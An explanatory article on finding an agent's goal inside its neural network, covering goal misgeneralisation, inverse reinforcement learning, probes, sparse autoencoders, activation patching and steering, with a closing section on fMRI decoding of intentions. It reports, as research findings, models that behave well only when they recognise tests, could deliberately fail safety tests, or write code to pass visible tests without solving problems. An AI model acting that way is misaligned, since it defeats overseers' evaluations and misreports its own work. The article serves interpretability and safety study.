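# Finding an Agent's Goal Inside Its Neural Network: Probes, Sparse Dictionaries and Lessons from Brain Decoding

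## What would count as a goal inside a network

Many artificial agents that learn by trial and error behave as though they pursue something. For example, a game character might head for a coin, or a simulated mouse for cheese. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining their internal workings, have tried to find what inside the network makes an agent pursue one thing rather than another. Much of their motive is safety, because engineers who could read an agent's goal could better predict its behaviour in untested situations. If they could also rewrite the goal, they could correct a bad one without retraining the agent. Neuroscientists work on a related problem when they try to decode from brain activity what a person intends or values.

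The simulated mouse is a convenient running example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents of this kind to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. That agent had been trained only in mazes where the cheese was in the top-right part.

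The mouse is a policy network, a neural network that takes in an observation, here a picture of the maze, and outputs a probability for each available move. It computes these probabilities through 15 layers of arithmetic, using 3.5 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward function, which scores what happens (the mouse earns a reward on reaching the cheese), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters over many attempts so that moves that led to more reward become more probable. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations, which are the numbers the network's units output while processing an input, change with every picture. About halfway through the network there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels. Each grid lines up with the picture like a coarse map.

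The reward function is part of the training program, not the network, and the trained mouse runs without it. If the mouse has a goal, it must lie in the network's learned parameters and the activations they produce.

### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

Researchers use the word "goal" for at least four different things.

| Meaning | In the maze agent | What finding it would amount to |
| --- | --- | --- |
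| **Target**: the particular thing or place the agent is heading for now | The square with the cheese, or the top-right corner | Activations that mark that square and shift when the destination shifts |
| **Plan**: the sequence of future actions or effects the agent has settled on, as represented inside it | The route: up, up, right, and so on | Activations that reveal later moves before the mouse makes them |
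| **Value estimate**: an internal signal of the reward to expect from a state or option | A number that rises as the mouse nears the cheese | Activations that track expected reward from square to square |
| **Standing objective**: what the agent tends to bring about across situations, which selects its targets and plans | Reaching the cheese wherever it lies, or reaching the corner whatever lies there | Something constant from maze to maze that determines which square becomes the target |

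Finding one of these does not mean finding the others. In a training maze, the mouse has nearly the same target whether its standing objective is cheese or the corner, because the cheese is near that corner. Value estimates can also differ from what drives the actions. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, they found that the critic had learned to associate reward with a location but the actor had not. A score need not reflect a long-term aim, either. In *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan describes an agent that adds a thousand points to any action that involves waving its left arm, then picks the action with the most points.

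The target is the easiest of the four to look for, since an experimenter can move the cheese and see which activations change. A standing objective by definition stays the same, so the experimenter has to compare agents with different training, or put one agent in situations where rival objectives would lead to different moves.

### Why behaviour does not settle the question

Watching the agent seems simpler than opening it up. The field of inverse reinforcement learning tries to do just that, inferring a reward function from behaviour, and its theorists have shown how little behaviour pins down. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that infinitely many reward functions yield exactly the behaviour an observer sees in any single task. A standard recipe for producing them, which goes back to 1999, starts from a reward F and any function Υ of the state, and sets

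F̃ = F + γΥ(next state) − Υ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on later rewards relative to earlier ones. Added up over an episode, with discounting, the extra terms cancel in pairs. What remains depends on where the agent started (provided Υ is zero at the end), so no route gains on any other and the best routes stay the best.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves something stronger for agents whose choices are partly random. For such an agent the best policy gives action *a* in state *s* the probability exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), where V is the value of the state, Q the value of taking the action there, and λ the amount of randomness. Now fix the observed probabilities π and choose V at will. The reward

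r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state)

reproduces π exactly. An observer who knew the mouse's every move probability in every square of a maze could still not work out which squares it valued highly. So in this setting behaviour leaves value estimates entirely open.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state doesn't change the best behaviour in any task, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants a good policy needs only a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Problems arise when objectives agree in training but differ elsewhere. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers this case. Suppose two objectives have the same best policies in every training environment, but in some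 other environment every policy that is best for the second is very poor for the first. Then a training process that selects only for performance in training may produce an agent that competently pursues the second objective in every environment. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are such a pair if the cheese is always in the corner during training.

More varied tests help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also shows that watching agents under different discount rates or environment dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that such experiments assume, among other things, that an agent maximises its utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet these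 conditions.

Lack of skill is one reason an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to its goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, navigate grids to a goal square. The share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids grew and the walls multiplied, though the instruction never changed. A tester who had only the scores might mistake the drop for a weaker pursuit of the goal. In a variant with a useless key on the grid, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. A second aim would explain this, but so would a misreading of the task or a habit from training data in which keys open things.

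Good performance is also ambiguous evidence of a system's goals. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with bad internal goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever doing so served those goals. Behavior also depends on what the agent believes. A mouse that walks to an empty corner may have the corner as its goal, or it may be after cheese that its internal map wrongly places there. An observer can at least guess at an animal's drives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that with language models both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so too many combinations of the two fit the same behavior.

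*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of objective. A system's *behavioural objective* is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. Arguably even a bottle cap has one, since some objective rates whatever the cap does as optimal. A *mesa-objective* is the objective that a trained network uses in an internal process of optimisation, so it is the only one of the two that an investigator could look for inside the network.

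### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran through the maze to that corner and ignored the cheese. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a flawed stand-in for what they want. The mouse was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, so its goal was not misspecified.

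To define goal misgeneralisation precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function and averages over the possible reward functions. The other treats it as a device following some fixed rule and averages over the possible rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the first explanation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of a goal, as Shah and colleagues make explicit, so an agent can meet either definition without having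 one for interpretability researchers to find.

The failure can persist despite clear evidence that something is wrong. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its reward. More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

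It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their own maze agents. They trained 108 agents to reach one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested them in new mazes containing two objects. They then fitted a single score to each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. These results suggest that the agents have a lasting objective shaped partly by earlier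 training. But because the scores were fitted to choices, they describe a behavioural objective, which several quite different mechanisms could produce.

### Rewriting the goal, if there is one to rewrite

In the simplest case, a network would contain a distinct search process that takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed that, with good enough interpretability tools, people could make such an AI safe by "retargeting the search". They would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, then find the search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept. For the mouse, this would mean finding a route-finder whose destination is set to "top-right corner" and changing it to "cheese".

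Wentworth explicitly assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search, one that works for a wide range of goals, and that the AI has a concept matching the desired goal. Retargeting the search also requires the goal to be represented separately, so that an editor can change it while the rest of the system keeps working. If all this holds, the proposal removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system's internal objective differs from the one its designers trained it on. Choosing a good objective remains as hard as before. Wentworth concedes that the editor would probably have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts, since no single concept may match it, and would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

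Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* dispute the first assumption. One argues that a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans, so it would compare only a handful, and most of the intelligence would lie in whatever generated them. Another gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search could in principle serve any aim but whose shortcuts are all designed for winning. If its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth answers that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. Without walls, for instance, the shortest route through a maze would be a straight line, so straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. How much of a trained network's skill is general in this way is an empirical question, and if a mouse's competence consisted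 of corner-reaching habits, it would have no route-finder to redirect.

Even a true search process would hold more than one goal at a time, because a good way to solve a hard problem is to split it into subgoals and run the same search on each. Wentworth therefore wants to rewrite only the outermost goal. If an editor overwrote a subgoal by mistake, the agent would change where it went next but then return to its original goal.

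On the rival view, an agent has no master goal to rewrite. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises an account by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which human values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, making the person more likely to seek that friend's company in similar situations. Turner also co-authored the study by Mini and colleagues, and the account applies easily to the mouse. The mouse would have one tendency to approach nearby cheese and another to move up and to the right, and whichever was stronger in a given maze would determine its move.

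Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, set out to look for the more unified kind of planner, a network that considers several possible futures, gives each a number and acts on the best. But in the AXRP interview he thinks the shard picture is probably more right than wrong about trained networks in general, and suspects that how far it applies depends on the task. A mouse that takes a wrong turn can walk back, but one bad push in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, can make the level unsolvable, so training there selects much harder for planning ahead. If the task does matter in this way, both pictures could be right about different networks. They still imply different limits on editing, since a goal slot could be set to any destination the network can represent, whereas turning tendencies up or down only changes the balance among ends that training has already instilled.

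### Three questions for every case

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that looking inside a network raises the same problem as watching its behavior, which is how to define the goal. For example, the mouse could be pursuing cheese, food or any yellow patch. This objection is stronger against broad claims about what an agent "really" wants than against narrower claims about particular activations. Three questions can turn a narrower claim into one that an experiment can test.

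1. *Is it decodable?* An outside observer should be able to predict the supposed goal from the network's activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. Success here is cheap. The picture of the maze already shows where the cheese is, so a probe may recover its position from activations that have no effect on the next move.

2. *Is it used?* Changing what the probe reads should change behaviour, and in the direction that the content predicts. If the activations mark the cheese on the left and an experimenter shifts the mark to the right, the mouse should tend to go right. Damage that merely makes it stumble into walls is no evidence that those activations served as a goal.

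3. *Does editing it redirect competent behaviour to a new end?* The mouse should find its way round the walls to a square of the experimenter's choosing, including squares where it never found a reward. An edit that makes it dither, or that tips it from one old habit to another, demonstrates influence and falls short of retargeting.

A researcher who answers yes to the third question still has to specify which of the four goals the answer concerns. If the mouse walks to a marked square because the later layers process the mark as cheese, the experimenter has moved the mouse's target without changing its standing objective.

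## What probes, sparse dictionaries and interventions can show

To find out whether the mouse's network represents the cheese's location, an experimenter can run the network on a few thousand mazes and record, for each one, the activations of one layer and whether the cheese was to the mouse's left or right. She then trains a probe to predict the cheese's side from the activations. If the probe succeeds, she edits the activations to see whether the mouse's moves change. If she does not know which variable to look for, she can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits the activations into simpler pieces, and then work out what each piece responds to.

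### Training a probe and checking its score

The standard probe is logistic regression. It treats the activations as a vector h and computes

p(left | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where w holds one weight per activation and b is a constant. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

average of −log p(correct label | h) + λ‖w‖².

The first term grows when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second keeps the weights small, and the experimenter chooses its strength λ. She then scores the probe on mazes held out of training. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a random "left" example more likely to be left than a random "right" one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

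The probe's weighted sum, w·h, measures how far each h lies along the direction w in the space of activations. An experimenter can easily follow up on the result by removing that direction from the activations or pushing them along it.

A probe may score highly even if the network has computed little, because the picture already shows the cheese. The experimenter should train the same kind of probe on the raw pixels, and another on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If the pixel probe does as well, the high score shows only that the layer kept information that was already in the picture. The comparison is more informative for variables that take some computing, such as the first turn on the route, which depends on all the walls in between.

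The score may also reflect the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that when activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, where the real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They added a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

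Limiting the probe's size restores some of the gap. Reducing the number of hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6, while accuracy stayed at about 97%. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

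A good control measures how well a probe could do by using a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat it, with an average lead in AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. A probe for the cheese's direction could similarly rely on the mouse's position, since the cheese is nearly always to the right when the mouse is at the left edge of the maze. The experimenter should therefore shuffle labels among pictures that show the mouse in the same square.

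Control tasks can mislead too. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random word labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations encode which word is present, and each random label is a fixed function of the word, so the activations hold information about the labels, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks.

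### A perfect score on an idle unit

A probe that passes all these checks may still be reading activations that don't affect the network's action. For example, a network might have two units, h1 and h2, which both equal +1 when the target is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The network's action is left when h1 is positive and right when h1 is negative, and nothing depends on h2. A probe trained on both units computes 0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 and is right every time.

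| Target on the left | h1 | h2 | Probe's score | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | +1 | +1 | 1 | Left |
| Set h2 to 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | Left |
| Reverse h1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Right |

Setting h2 to 0 halves the probe's score but doesn't change the action. Reversing only h1 reverses the action and makes the score 0, which doesn't indicate either left or right.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because h1 and h2 agree in every example. Any positive weights that add up to 1 would give the same scores, and the penalty on ‖w‖² pushes the weights to be equal. The weights depend on the recordings and the penalty, not on how the rest of the network uses each unit. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they can decode a brain signal that isn't needed for a decision.

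### Ablation, patching and steering

*Ablation* removes something and measures what changes. The experimenter can set a unit to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input chosen at random. To remove a direction w of length 1 from a whole vector of activations, she computes

h′ = h − (w·h)w,

and lets the network carry on from h′.

*Activation patching* is a more direct test of what the activations represent. The experimenter runs the network on a maze with the cheese on the left and stores the activations. She then runs it on a matching maze with the cheese on the right, and at the chosen unit or layer she overwrites the activations with the stored ones. The later layers compute as usual. If M is the network's preference for left over right, the effect of the patch is

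(M with patch − M in the right maze) / (M in the left maze − M in the right maze),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully transfers the preference. Patching h1 in the two-unit network gives 1, and patching h2 gives 0.

*Steering* adds a vector v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. A simple choice of v is the average activation over mazes with the cheese on the left minus the average over mazes with it on the right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a practical use of this method on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness of being tested, the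 rate rose to about 8%.

Changing a network's behavior by pushing its activations along a probe's direction shows that the direction as a whole affects behavior, but not that any particular component of it does. In the two-unit network, subtracting 2 from both units switches the output from left to right, even though one of those units has no effect on the output.

### Removing what a probe has found

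Probing and ablation work well together, as in the method introduced by *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). Researchers train a linear probe for some property, remove the directions it relies on, and train a new probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they check whether the model can still perform its task.

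Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, at the last layer before its output. BERT normally predicted 94% of words correctly. Linear probes identified a word's detailed part of speech with 90% accuracy, and removing that information cut BERT's accuracy to 12%. The probes were also 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information barely changed BERT's accuracy, which rose by 0.2 points. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property was removed.

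Removing directions can lower accuracy whatever information they carry, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions. For detailed parts of speech, random removal left accuracy at 56%, compared with 12% for targeted removal. For the grammatical relations between words, the method had to remove 738 directions. Removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy to 12%, compared with 7% for targeted removal, which is weak evidence that information about grammatical relations in particular matters. The researchers also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the grammatical relations had also removed other information.

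The result on phrases applies to only one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry them forward after that. Similarly, a target that an agent does not use in a late layer could still have guided its choice of move in an earlier one.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what somebody thought to label. An SAE needs none. It has an encoder, which turns the activations h into a much longer list of numbers f,

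f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions:

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ.

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

over a large number of inputs, with the length of each dᵢ fixed so that the SAE cannot shrink the penalty by making f small and d large. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty drives most entries of f to zero on any given input, so that a few features have to account for each h. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest entries. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and give it a description, or have a language model write one.

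Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. An experimenter can ablate a feature by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from h. She can also split a probe's score into contributions from each feature, since the score w·h is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ) over all features, plus a constant.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this to look for the two-unit problem in a real language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements, such as claims about cities or inventors. An existing probe on layer 20 activations from just before the answer separated the true statements from the false ones with an AUC of 0.98. An SAE for that layer had 16,384 features.

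The researchers ranked these features in two ways. One ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used the gradient of the model's output, which measures how much the output would shift between "True" and "False" if the feature's activation changed slightly. Only 12 of the top 100 features in one ranking were also in the top 100 of the other. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the features that best matched the probe were still not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

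They then ablated groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists (shared features) flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. The probe-only features are the real counterparts of h2, though they have some effect on the answers. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%, a much narrower gap than 27% against 6%.

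The ranking by w·dᵢ is part of the problem because it doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature can align perfectly with the probe but contribute almost nothing to its score because it rarely fires. Tiwari and colleagues also picked 16 features by how much they added to the probe's score, which takes activation into account. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing 16 shared features in the same comparison flipped 12.1%. So the probe did contain usable information about what drives the answers, but inspecting its weights alone was a poor way to extract it.

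Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the 16 shared features accounted for two-thirds of that. Most answers did not change, even though the direction separates true from false almost perfectly.

Most of the flips also went from "True" to "False". In a run of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers in that direction and 4 in the other. Accuracy, already down to 40% under the instruction to deceive, fell to 33%. The edit therefore biased the model towards saying "False" and did not make it more honest. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and dropped to 10% with all 126 removed, since the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. These results come from a single model, layer, SAE and task.

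A second probe, on the model Qwen3-8B, detected code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the probe kept only 26% of its score. The rest came from the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing 50 selected features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstructions but only 2% on the real activations, so testing only the reconstructions would have greatly exaggerated those features' importance.

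### Can researchers trust the dictionary?

If SAE features are the concepts a model works with, they should help with practical tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes trained on raw activations, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. The ordinary probes did better on average, and SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. Adding SAE probes to the set of available methods brought no average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced, and plain logistic regression did better when labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected SAEs to help in all three conditions.

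SAE probes also performed worse on unfamiliar inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French text because it did not respond to the French phrase. The label "living room" would therefore be too broad, and a feature labelled "goal" could have the same problem.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got similar results when they tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including users whose tricks were absent from the training data. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 SAE features worked on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than those trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team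 made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

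A good defence of SAEs is that they can surface concepts nobody thought to probe for. The Google DeepMind essay calls them a powerful tool for this kind of discovery. Its examples include features that mark whether a model knows facts about a given person or thing, and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. It recommends building a labelled dataset once there is something specific to study. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even perfect features might offer only a mild advantage on classification tasks, so poor results there don't rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

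Yet the claim about discovery also needs baselines. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an SAE feature that separated the two but responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover a flaw in the data, which was that the AI text ended in a full stop more often. They later found that they could have discovered the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at what activated it most. But that probe was trained with labels for human and AI text. Nobody has comparable labels for an agent's unknown objective, so the case for SAEs is strongest there.

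### Could single neurons be enough?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in a well-known image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers would then have to separate the concepts before studying them.

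In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this diagnosis was wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Many uses that seem unrelated grew out of the main one. For example, a neuron that detects the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Earlier support came from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), which found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

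*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) supports the claim that individual neurons are interpretable, partly by showing that few of them matter at a time. In one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the parts tested raised prediction error by just 2.9%. A critical response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 38% to 22%, but the largest model still needs about 20 times as many neurons per word or word-piece as the smallest. Even if each neuron can be interpreted, the whole computation may therefore be too large to follow.

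Readable neurons are attractive for interventions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the running vector that all the layers read from and add to. The neuron is in effect a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Working with neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that spoiled the second test by Tiwari and colleagues, but not the two-unit problem, since h2 is a readable neuron.

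Anthropic's interpretability team has long been among the groups most committed to understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now puts more of its effort into research that could help safety work within 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations.

### How interventions mislead

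Intervening gives stronger evidence than probing, but an edit can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own. In the two-unit network, h1 is always +1 or −1. Setting h1 to 0 makes the action depend on the sign of zero, so what the network does next is not evidence of how it treats left and right. Replacing h1 with its average has the same effect, because the average is also 0. Swapping in a value from another run keeps the unit within its normal range, though in a large network it may still create a combination of activations that never normally occurs.

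Tiwari and colleagues took precautions against this. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case after their ablations, and removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length. Removing the 16 features that best matched the probe took away 13.9% but flipped fewer answers, so the amount of damage alone does not explain the result. Checking that the model still answers "True" or "False" is a weak test, though, because a confused model can still produce one of two words.

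Patching can also activate a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. Suppose the two-unit network has a third unit, h3, which is 0 in every maze, and the action is the sign of h1 + 2·h3. The unit h2 still has no effect on the action. The direction that combines h2 and h3 equally tracks the target perfectly, because h2 does. With the target on the right, the three units are (−1, −1, 0). Patching this one direction from a run with the target on the left adds 1 to both h2 and h3, which gives (−1, 0, 1). The action is now the sign of −1 + 2, so the network goes left.

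The patch has fully reversed the behaviour, even though the experimenter has not found where the network represents its target. She has combined h2, which carries the information but has no influence on behaviour, with h3, which has influence but never carries the information. She can discover this by patching h2 and h3 separately, since neither patch changes the behaviour, or by noticing that h3 has taken a value it never has in normal runs. The edit would still count as control over the agent, since the agent does go left, but it doesn't show how the agent chooses its target when nobody interferes.

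Redundancy causes the opposite error, making a part that the network uses look idle. Suppose that the action is the sign of h1 + h2, and that h1 and h2 have the same sign. Setting either one to 0 leaves the action unchanged, so an experimenter who tested one unit at a time would dismiss both. Real networks do spread information in this way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Later layers can also compensate for the loss of an earlier component, so removing it can understate its normal contribution.

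Ablating units in groups helps if the results are compared with those from random groups of the same size. Recording the network's preference as well as its final choice also helps. With h1 set to 0, the network still goes left, but the sum behind that decision drops from 2 to 1. The flip rates reported by Tiwari and colleagues do not reflect such changes. No answers flipped in two of their twelve categories of statement, perhaps because the model's preference there was too strong for a small ablation to overturn.

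## Decoding intentions from human brain activity

Neuroscientists have trained probes on brain activity since the early 2000s. They call the method decoding, and use it to tell from a recording which of several things a person was doing or preparing to do. Their data are much poorer than an interpretability researcher's. A researcher can read the maze agent's activations exactly and as often as they like, whereas a brain scanner gives a slow, noisy average over huge numbers of neurons.

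### How a classifier reads a scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of nearby neurons. Every two or three seconds, the scanner produces one number for each voxel, a box of tissue often about 3 millimetres across.

Older analyses averaged the voxels in a region to see whether the region became more active. Pattern decoding keeps the voxels separate. *Canonical template tracking* (Palenciano, Senoussi and colleagues, 2023) explains that each pattern of activity is treated as a point in a space with one axis per voxel, and a classifier looks for a boundary between the points from different conditions. Suppose two voxels read 3 and 1 when someone prepares to add, and 1 and 3 when they prepare to subtract. The average is 2 both times, but a classifier that compares the voxels can tell which operation the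 person is preparing.

Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, tested whether such patterns reveal a choice that a person is keeping secret. On each trial, participants saw the word "select" and chose whether to add or subtract. Two numbers appeared after a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, and two seconds later a screen showed four answers: the right one for addition, the right one for subtraction and two wrong ones. The participant's answer revealed which task they had chosen. Because the answers appeared in random positions, participants could not know during the delay which button they would need, so the classifier could not succeed by detecting preparation for a particular finger movement.

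Eight people each completed eight runs of 32 trials. For each run, the researchers estimated two patterns of activity in a small sphere of voxels, one for the delays before addition and one for the delays before subtraction. They trained a linear classifier on the 14 patterns from seven runs and tested it on the two from the eighth, repeating this until each run had served as the test. This procedure, called cross-validation, prevents the classifier from scoring well by memorising noise in its training data. They repeated the analysis with the sphere in different positions to map accuracy across the prefrontal cortex.

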